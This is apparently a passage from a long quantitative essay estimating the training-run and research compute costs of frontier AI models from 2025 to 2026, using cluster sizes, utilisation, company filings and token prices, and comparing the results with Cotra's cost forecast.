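The number of chips comes from an outside estimate and an analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric means of the three ranges are 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million.

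Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion. But all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the cost has an 80% chance of being between about $205 million and $750 million. The number of chips contributes the most to this uncertainty. The range is much wider than the one for Grok 4 only because Epoch AI included uncertainty about the hours, so the evidence for GPT-4.5 isn't necessarily worse.

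The cluster estimate fits a remark by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. The programmer Willison, in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, quotes him as saying that the model used ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4. Ten times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 185 million H100-hours would produce at 32% utilisation.

The cluster-based estimate doesn't fit Epoch AI's own list of large models, which gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI inferred that figure from test scores and marks it as low-precision. For both to be right, the chips would have had to run at just 10% utilisation for months. At 35% utilisation, that much compute would cost about $100 million, a quarter of the cluster-based estimate.

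The low figure is probably due to the method, which infers computation from test scores and so assumes that a model performs about as well as others of its size. Many people thought GPT-4.5 was disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. When a large run produces an unimpressive model, this method underestimates the run's cost.

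### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

Each numbered version of GPT up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to the returns to post-training.

Before the autumn of 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made post-training so much more productive that tripling it became at least as useful as tripling pre-training. This gave developers a strong reason to scale up post-training first. For a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training costs another $4 million, while tripling pre-training costs another $400 million.

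Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training produce a model as good as one that would previously have cost $202 million, including $200 million for pre-training. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data, and the saving varies by test. The $200 million is best treated as a round number for GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI says in a note to the same article that it expects the real cost to be only slightly below Grok 4's.

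OpenAI could have made a still better model by applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, or to another model of that size, but Epoch AI thinks the company didn't have time. Post-training at scale needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model because it has to generate so many attempts. It also needs good training problems, which take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been consistently better than OpenAI's at coding, and many people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and used it to teach a smaller one.

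A shortage of chips made the same choice more attractive. Continuing the hundredfold pattern from GPT-4 would have required a run well above 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You told Transformer that even 10²⁷ would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, which it also needed for serving customers and running experiments. Tying up around half of them for three months, he said, "would be pretty irresponsible". At 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have cost $1.6 billion.

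Epoch AI's argument is about FLOP, and the saving in dollars was probably smaller. If GPT-5 used half as many FLOP as GPT-4.5, and a fifth of them went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, it would have cost about three-quarters as much. Epoch AI gives no dollar estimate for GPT-5, and OpenAI hasn't published how it split the compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the claim that GPT-5 was cheaper is less certain than the claim that it used fewer FLOP.

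Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. It bases this on OpenAI's projected spending on research and training computation, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The imbalance that favoured post-training could not last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training computation would match it in eight months, and tripling either would then take the same amount of additional computation. Epoch AI therefore expected the next flagship, GPT-6, to use more computation than GPT-4.5. You was more cautious about pre-training alone and did not expect a 10²⁷-FLOP run before 2027.

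### The newest model and the most expensive run

Until GPT-4, observers could expect each new flagship model to set a record for training cost. By 2025 they no longer could. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its computation. Over the same period, the computation used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to Epoch AI, while Grok 3, released the same month, cost around ten times as much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the cost of the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet in similar terms. He added that its training hadn't involved any larger or more expensive model, so that figure, at least, didn't leave out the cost of a model used to teach it.

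| Model | Release | Estimated run cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | $40 million | Launch statements, $2 an hour |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | $400 million | Launch statements, $2 an hour |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | A few tens of millions | Anthropic's comments |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $390 million | Cluster size and dates |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $80–320 million | Speculative FLOP range, 35% utilisation, $2 an hour |
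| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | Scaled up from Grok 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No dollar estimate | Probably fewer FLOP than GPT-4.5 |

Spending more didn't reliably produce a better model either. Transformer reports that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and quotes Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". A company with plenty of chips but less refined methods may well train the most expensive model of the year and still not have the best one.

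Cotra forecast the cost of the most expensive run, whichever model it produced, so GPT-5's smaller size doesn't count against her projection. A fair comparison for 2025 has to use Grok 4, or a costlier run that the public doesn't know about. There may have been one, since Stanford HAI reports that Amodei said in July 2024 that runs costing around $1 billion were already under way, far more than any of the central estimates above. He may have been including experiments or using a higher price per chip-hour, or he may have known of a run whose model never appeared under a recognisable name.

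## Early 2026: how much of a company's compute spending goes to final runs

Training costs are much higher when experiments are included. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went to the final runs of the models it released.

News reports often present a year's R&D total as the cost of training. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI takes to mean all of the company's R&D compute for the year. This covers trial runs of many sizes, synthetic data and unreleased models, as well as the final runs of several released models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports much larger commitments of $542–567 billion, drawn from the prospectus for a stock-market listing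 that Anthropic published in October 2026. But these are contracts for future capacity, some lasting 20 years, and Anthropic will use much of it to serve customers.

### Two Chinese filings and an estimate for OpenAI

When the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed their R&D compute spending. They also publish most of their models, so an outsider can estimate the cost of the final runs and compare it with total R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu did this in March 2026 and compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

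A company pays for a model's computation some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released in a period that began one quarter later. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they counted the base model's training only once.

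They didn't know the utilisation or the hourly price behind each model's cost, so they ran the conversion from FLOP to dollars 50,000 times with random values for both. The hourly price had a 10% chance of being below $1.50 and a 10% chance of being above $3. In each run, they used the same price and utilisation for every model, because they considered both to depend mostly on the market and the period. This widens the final range, because an overestimate for one model can't cancel an underestimate for another.

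| Company | R&D compute | Share going to final runs | Rough range | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 6–17% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 10–50% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 6–25% | $27 million |

The ranges are approximate and calculated from the published inputs. Uncertainty about price and utilisation alone gives each cost estimate a 90% range from about half to twice its value, which determines the range for Z.ai. MiniMax's range is wider because one of its models is especially uncertain. OpenAI's is an 80% range and reflects only the uncertainty about GPT-4.5. Even at the top of the widest range, final runs account for at most half of R&D compute.

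The shares cover all the models a company released in the period, so the largest single run is a smaller part of the total. GPT-4.5's run cost roughly $390 million, about 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending for 2024.

### How reliable the shares are

The $5 billion figure for OpenAI rests partly on a guess about accounting. Press reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that the $1 billion was one year's portion of a larger bill. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading the bill over two years, for a total of $2 billion. If OpenAI was spreading it over four years, R&D compute would total $7 billion and the share going to final runs would fall to 7%. If the $1 billion was the whole bill, the share would rise to 12%.

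The reports were based on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections. Epoch AI checked the total against other evidence. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and was losing a lot of money, so it must have spent well over $4 billion, and compute was probably most of that.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generation model. MiniMax did not disclose enough to calculate the model's training FLOP precisely. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training total, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million in the table. They consider a large figure reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025.

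Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the R&D total. If Hailuo used about a third of R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, the share for the remaining models would be 18%. If Hailuo 02 cost the full $51 million, final runs would make up 48% of MiniMax's R&D compute.

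The total for MiniMax may also be too low. In a separate comparison of company spending, Epoch AI lists $142 million of R&D compute for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's $141 million for a full year that includes those months. The two figures can't both be right if they count the same things. If the last quarter of 2024 added $30 million, the share going to final runs would be about 19%.

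For Z.ai, the same comparison lists $183 million for the first half of 2025, about 85% of the $216 million for the full year. When spending grows that fast, the assumed delay between paying for a model and releasing it greatly affects the ratio. The $216 million also covers only what Z.ai paid outside companies for computation. Z.ai owns some hardware, and including its cost would raise the R&D total and lower the share.

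None of these problems threatens the main finding, that most R&D compute goes to something other than final runs, but they make it hard to say whether MiniMax really differs from the other two. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can skip experiments whose results they already know, but they call the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax seems to fit their expectation. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, which would be one way of learning from a leading company. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's without Hailuo.

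The shares also measure dollars rather than FLOP. Researchers' chips sit idle between experiments, and jobs fail or wait for bug fixes, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less useful computation than one spent on a final run. If final runs achieve twice the utilisation of other R&D work, a company that puts 10% of its R&D money into them gets 18% of its R&D FLOP from them.

### A larger multiplier for experiments

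Dividing R&D compute spending by the cost of final runs gives 4.4 for MiniMax, 8.1 for Z.ai and 10.4 for OpenAI. All three are above Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4.

Cottier and colleagues' factor is meant to cover the development of one model, whereas a factor based on a company's R&D total also includes basic research, abandoned products and early work on models that will come out a year or two later. That early work is a large part of the budget at a company whose spending doubles or triples every year. The true factor for GPT-4.5 is therefore probably below 10, but it could easily be above 4. With a factor of 4, developing GPT-4.5 would have taken about $1.6 billion of compute, a third of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

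### Company totals and the cost of serving customers

R&D is only part of what these companies spend on compute. They also need chips to run their models for customers, which the industry calls inference.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
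| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their filings. Anthropic's figures are less certain. Epoch AI derived the $2.7 billion from The Information's report of a 40% gross margin on revenue of $4.5 billion, treating the other 60% of revenue as the cost of inference.

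OpenAI's total compute spending has grown quickly since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), media reports put its cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The latest figure for R&D alone is a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. If both 2025 figures are right, R&D was 56% of the total, down from 74% the year before. A lower R&D share would make sense for a company whose user numbers are growing fast, but the two figures come from different reports, and the R&D figure is a forecast.

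Anthropic's prospectus provides firmer totals. The company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing in November added a third-quarter figure of $9.863 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $433 million for all of 2023 and calculates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

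| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per dollar of this expense |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | $4.4 billion | $0.58 |
| October–December 2025 | About $3.0 billion | $0.67–0.69 |
| January–March 2026 | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The value for the last quarter of 2025 is calculated from that quarter's revenue of $2.04 billion and the ratio that *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports for it. This brings the 2025 total to about $7.4 billion. The Information's figures for training and inference add up to $6.8 billion, 8% less, so the reported $4.1 billion for R&D is at least compatible with the accounts.

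Part of the increase in the third quarter of 2026 came from higher prices. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the increase included $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost Anthropic far more than capacity under its long-term contracts. In May, Epoch AI had already estimated that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year. Anthropic's spending in 2026 therefore grew faster than the amount of computation it used.

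#### Splitting Anthropic's 2026 total

The expense line in the prospectus combines research with serving customers, so Sacra warns that revenue divided by this expense isn't a gross margin. Strauss and O'Reilly add that the filing doesn't report how many tokens Anthropic processed for customers or what each one cost. An outsider with both numbers could calculate the cost of inference and subtract it from the total.

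The accounts do rule out one simple assumption. If inference had still cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue, as in Epoch AI's figures for 2025, it would have come to $19.9 billion on the $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for those months was $18.8 billion. Inference must have become much cheaper relative to revenue, since Anthropic was also training new models. The amount left for R&D depends on how much cheaper:

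| Assumed inference cost per dollar of revenue | Inference, January–September 2026 | Left for R&D |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $6.6 billion | $12.2 billion |
| $0.30 | $10.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
| $0.40 | $13.3 billion | $5.5 billion |

These three values are illustrations, and the true value could fall outside their range. Under any of them, Anthropic would have spent more on R&D compute in nine months than in all of 2025.

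Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals aren't directly comparable either. Both companies sell access to their models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales and pays for the computation, whereas until 2026 OpenAI booked only 20% and didn't pay for the computation. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these services, so its total includes a large inference cost of a kind that OpenAI's total omitted.

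Future filings may be even harder to interpret. Anthropic used to buy computation mainly as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, and accountants treat those leases more like investments, so the reported expense could change even if the company keeps using the same number of chips.

### Whether the final run is the right unit

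Final runs account for a tenth of R&D compute, so their cost may be a poor measure of AI spending. OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 without first running smaller experiments to find out which designs and data would work at that size. A cost estimate that excludes those experiments shows what someone who already knew how to make the model would pay.

GPT-5 makes the objection more serious, because its final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Anyone who followed only the cost of OpenAI's flagship runs would have concluded that the company was cutting back, even though its R&D compute was projected to grow by 80% that year, according to Epoch AI's figures.

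But R&D compute spending is hard to compare across models because it covers everything a company develops in a year. OpenAI's $5 billion supported GPT-4o, the video model Sora, the first reasoning models and GPT-4.5, along with research that fed into GPT-5. The cost of an experiment shared among these models can't be divided in any one correct way. Only the cost of a final run clearly belongs to a single model. That cost is also close to what a competitor would pay to copy the result, and Denain and Wu point out that this may be a small fraction of what the original developer spent.

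The cost of a single run is the right figure to use with Cotra's projection, because she compares the largest affordable run with the FLOP needed to train one transformative model. FLOP spent on experiments don't count toward that requirement. If OpenAI had spent its $9 billion for 2025 on one run, at Cotra's price-performance for that year, the run would have used 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is almost six times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and no company is known to have trained a model with that much compute in 2025.

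Cotra accounted for other costs separately, by assuming that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run. Her $1 billion final run for 2025 therefore implies a project cost of $2.5–12.4 billion in 2025 dollars. OpenAI's $9 billion in R&D compute spending falls inside this range, though it covers several projects and leaves out salaries. It is more comparable to Cotra's project cost than to her $1 billion for a final run, and comparing it with the $1 billion would make her forecast look far too low.

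R&D budgets still help explain why the largest known runs cost less than $1 billion. A quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 would have paid for a $1.25 billion run, almost exactly the projected cost for 2025. OpenAI couldn't have moved the money freely, since a run that size would have needed more preparatory experiments and enough chips in one place. Even so, OpenAI spent most of its R&D compute budget on other research, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason it didn't train a billion-dollar model.

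## 2026: inferring the cost of undisclosed runs

The main candidates for the most expensive run of 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, xAI's Grok 5 and Google's Gemini 4. Outsiders have less information about these models than they had about GPT-4.5 or Grok 4. The most detailed public guess about Mythos 5 implies a pre-training cost of roughly $900 million. OpenAI's budget suggests a cost of between $0.8 billion and $2 billion for its largest run of the year. Neither estimate is based on a developer's account of its chips, training time or FLOP.

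### What is public

Epoch AI's research summary names Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, but this may be out of date. The summary lists a dataset launched on 9 September 2026, so Epoch AI has edited it since then, but other parts are out of date. It gives the largest known data centre as a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, instead gives Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Colossus 2 is owned by SpaceXAI, which was called xAI before it became part of SpaceX.

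The cost estimates show the same gap. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time, in 2023 dollars. In data up to July 2026, the record was roughly ten times GPT-4's cost of $40 million, or about $400 million. Grok 4's $490 million comes to about $460 million in 2023 dollars, so Grok 4 or a run of similar cost apparently still held the record a year after Grok 4's release. A billion-dollar run would have pushed the ratio above 20. The absence of such a run from the database is only weak evidence that none took place, since Epoch AI noted in May that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

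Executives have said little that helps estimate the cost of undisclosed runs. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called training and serving models "a really big upfront cost" but gave no amount, R&D World reported. In 2024 Dario Amodei guessed that the cost of a run would rise from around $1 billion to a few billion in 2025, according to the Marketing AI Institute. No central estimate for a 2025 run exceeds $490 million, so his forecasts are a poor guide to 2026.

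A few other remarks help date the runs or suggest their size. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, inside the company on 24 February 2026, so pre-training must have finished before then. In March, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company had finished pre-training a model codenamed Spud and expected to have it ready within weeks. Elon Musk posted in April that seven models were in training on Colossus 2, including one with 10 trillion parameters.

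Developers do publish their prices. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity because of its "large increase in capabilities", and charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50. In November Anthropic cut the price again, to $8 and $40, for both Fable 5.2, which is for general use, and Mythos 5.2, which is for cybersecurity (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) puts these prices 20% below those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which implies that Astra costs about $10 and $50. Fable and Mythos have identical prices, which suggests that they share a pre-trained model. If so, its cost should be counted only once.

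### The hardware guess for Mythos 5

An independent analyst, writing on an online forum, guesses that pre-training Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.6 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. The guess starts from electricity. The analyst assumes that a leading company had 1–2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and could give 300 megawatts of it to one pre-training run. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s, or for 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which have about the same combined speed. The remaining assumptions are three months of training, 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation:

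200,000 chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 91 days × 86,400 seconds = 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The date is the only part of this calculation specific to Mythos 5. Anthropic did have enough chips for the assumed cluster, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The assumed cluster is about a sixth of that. OpenAI seems to have committed a larger share of its chips to GPT-4.5. Interpolating between Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2023 and the end of 2024 gives OpenAI about 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, and the central estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster is 63,000 chips, almost a third of that total.

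Extending the long-run trend of fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute from Grok 4's release to 24 February 2026 gives a similar estimate, 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The close match is partly luck, because Grok 4's FLOP count is so uncertain.

The weakest assumption is that the cluster ran at 40% of its peak 8-bit throughput. DeepSeek-V3's training run reached only 17%. At 20%, the cluster would have performed about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, hardly more than was used to train Grok 4.

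The run may also have lasted longer than three months. Epoch AI finds that increasingly long frontier runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. It expects them to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. A six-month run on the same cluster would double both the FLOP and the cost. But Anthropic was adding chips quickly in 2025, so the earlier a run began, the harder it would have been to set aside 200,000 chips for it.

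### What the guess implies in dollars

The same 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP can cost twice as much under one conversion as under another:

| Conversion | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the 8-bit peak, $2 an hour | 440 million | $0.9 billion |
| Grok 4's FLOP per dollar | 640 million | $1.3 billion |
| 40% of the 16-bit peak, $2 an hour | 910 million | $1.8 billion |

The $1.8 billion figure contradicts the guess it is based on. It uses the usual assumption that chips run at 40% of their 16-bit peak, which gives 910 million H100-hours. Supplying those hours in three months would take about 417,000 H100s, but the analyst derived the total FLOP from a guess of 200,000.

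Pricing the cluster's chip-hours is safer than estimating the cost from FLOP, because an error in the assumed utilisation then does not affect the result. Two hundred thousand chips running for 91 days supply 437 million chip-hours, which cost $870 million at $2 each, or $660 million to $1.3 billion across Epoch AI's price range.

The analyst's figures for earlier models also support this approach. For the largest models of 2025, the analyst assumed 100,000 H100s under the same conditions, and thought GPT-4.5 was probably on that scale. Those assumptions give about $440 million and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's evidence on the cluster and dates suggests $390 million, so the two costs agree to within about 12%, but the FLOP figure is three times what Andrej Karpathy's remark about GPT-4.5 implies. For Claude Opus 4, the analyst assumed 50,000 H100s, partly because Anthropic had said in December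 2024 that a planned Amazon cluster would have five times the computing power behind its leading models at the time. Three months on 50,000 chips would cost $220 million, within the $80–320 million range given earlier for that model.

An estimate based on the cost of building a data centre gives a similar amount. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. At that rate, 300 megawatts of capacity would cost $11.4 billion to build. If the whole data centre lost value at 32% a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues use for chips, three months of use would cost $910 million, plus about $70 million in running costs. The true figure should be somewhat lower, because buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips.

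All of these figures leave out post-training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 23% more chip-hours than Grok 3. The same increase would raise Mythos 5's cost from $870 million to $1.1 billion, and reinforcement learning that used as many chip-hours as pre-training would raise it to $1.7 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost more than $1 billion if post-training used more than about 14% as many chip-hours as pre-training.

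The chance that pre-training alone cost more than $1 billion depends mostly on the number of chips. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Anthropic used between 100,000 and 400,000 chips, and that the run's length and hourly price per chip have the same ranges as Epoch AI's for GPT-4.5 (90–165 days and $1.50–3). If the errors are independent and log-normal, the middle estimate for pre-training is $1.2 billion, with an 80% range of $0.5–2.9 billion, and the chance that it exceeded $1 billion is a little over 60%. The middle estimate is higher than the one from the analyst's assumptions because the typical run is longer. The range for the number of chips is a guess, so these odds are only illustrative.

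### What token prices reveal about size

A model's price per token seems to give a separate way to estimate its training cost. A larger model needs more computation per token, so it should cost more to run, and developers usually train larger models on more data. The analyst used this reasoning in four steps to check the hardware guess.

First comes the size of the model. Meta's experiments for Llama 3.1 suggested about 40 training tokens per parameter for a dense model. For a model that uses one parameter in eight for any given token, research on such designs suggests three times as many per active parameter, or 120. With the usual shortcut, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP then fits a model with N active parameters where

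6 × N × 120N = 1.3 × 10²⁷

so N is about 1.3 trillion, with 10 trillion parameters in total and 160 trillion training tokens.

For the model to read a million input tokens takes 2 × 1.3 trillion × 1 million, or 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An Nvidia GB300 chip, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's, would need about a quarter of an hour at 60% utilisation, which costs $0.79 at $3.30 per chip-hour. Memory speed limits how fast the chip generates output tokens, which cost about $12.50 per million.

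The analyst then estimated what an average customer pays. About 98% of the service's tokens are input, and most of those are repeats of earlier text, for which Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price. At Mythos 5's prices, the margin over computing costs is 88–89%, which the analyst compared with SemiAnalysis's claim that Anthropic's margin on such sales exceeds 85%.

The margin is consistent with the guess, but also with very different guesses. On the same assumptions, a model with half as many active parameters would have a margin of 92–93%, and one with twice as many would have a margin of 82%. Training computation grows with the square of the model's size, so the smaller model would have taken a quarter of the FLOP and the larger one four times as many. A sixteenfold range in training computation therefore changes the margin by about eleven percentage points, and outsiders don't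 know the true margin to within eleven points.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to training. The input price fell by 60% from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, and more suitable hardware, competition and the wider release explain this better than a drop in training computation. If price tracked the number of active parameters, Mythos 5 would have needed 84% less training computation, which nobody has suggested, and the 20% price cut in November would imply another 36% reduction. With margins this high, Anthropic can cut prices substantially without changing the model.

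### What newer chips would change

The analyst assumed H100s or Trainium 2 chips because those were available in large numbers by late 2025. A run later in 2026 could have used Blackwell chips, which deliver more computation per dollar. The table uses 40% of peak 8-bit throughput for every chip. Prices for chips other than the H100 are the analyst's estimates for multi-year contracts.

| Chip | Price per chip-hour | FLOP per dollar | Cost of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
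|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.00 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | $0.90 billion |
| Trainium 2 | $1.23 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | $0.85 billion |
| GB300, contract from late 2025 | $3.30 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | $0.60 billion |
| GB300, contract from mid-2026 | $3.96 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | $0.72 billion |

At the older rental price, Blackwell chips would have cut the cost by a third. By mid-2026, higher rents had offset about 40% of that saving.

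Buyers without long contracts paid far more. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That is at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour. Anthropic presumably signed because it needed capacity immediately, and it may have used most of those chips to serve customers. But at that price, the 437 million hours assumed for Mythos 5 would have cost $2.5 billion. The type of contract affects the cost of a run in the second half of 2026 more than the type of chip does.

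### Working down from company budgets

Company budgets can be used to check cost estimates without guessing the size of a cluster. The calculation multiplies a year's spending on computation by the share that goes to research and development (R&D), then by the share of R&D spending that goes to final runs. Only the budget comes from the company, so the results illustrate what is plausible but can't replace an estimate of a particular run.

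Greg Brockman put OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 at $50 billion. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and the same split in 2026 would leave $25 billion for R&D. For Anthropic, the relevant budget is the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI lists for R&D compute in 2025, since the Mythos run probably took place mostly in that year.

The shares come from the previous section, except for GPT-5's. If GPT-5 cost three-quarters as much as GPT-4.5, as in the earlier example, its run accounted for about 3% of the roughly $9 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on R&D compute in 2025.

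| Share of R&D compute | Where the share comes from | Anthropic, $4.1 billion | OpenAI, $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | GPT-5 alone, illustrative | $0.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 8% | GPT-4.5 alone | $0.3 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 10% | All of OpenAI's final runs, 2024 | $0.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 23% | All of MiniMax's final runs | $0.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 50% | Top of MiniMax's range | $2.1 billion | $12.5 billion |

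The last three rows cover all the models that a company released, so they are upper limits for the largest one. For OpenAI, the rows for single models are the most relevant, and they give $0.8–2 billion. Its largest run could have cost less than $1 billion only if it used less than 4% of the company's R&D compute, half of GPT-4.5's share. That may well be the case, since GPT-5 seems to have used a share that small. OpenAI may also be using more of its compute to serve customers. If R&D gets only 30% of the $50 billion, a run with GPT-4.5's share would cost $1.2 billion, and one with GPT-5's share would cost $0.5 billion.

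The Anthropic column is harder to reconcile with the hardware guess. Pre-training Mythos 5 for $870 million would have taken 21% of the company's R&D compute for 2025, well over twice GPT-4.5's share at OpenAI. At $1.8 billion, it would have taken 44%, close to the top of the range that Denain and Wu found for all of MiniMax's models combined.

Timing explains part of the difference. Anthropic was growing so fast that a run at the turn of the year could draw on much more money than the 2025 average. Its compute expense from October 2025 to March 2026 was about $6.4 billion. If 60% of that went to R&D, as Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest, Anthropic spent $3.8 billion on R&D compute in those six months. Pre-training at $870 million would be 23% of that, a large share for one model but believable for a company trying to overtake its rivals. Pre-training at $1.8 billion would be nearly half.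 The budget therefore supports a cost near $0.9 billion much better than one near $1.8 billion, though the cost could also be well below either.

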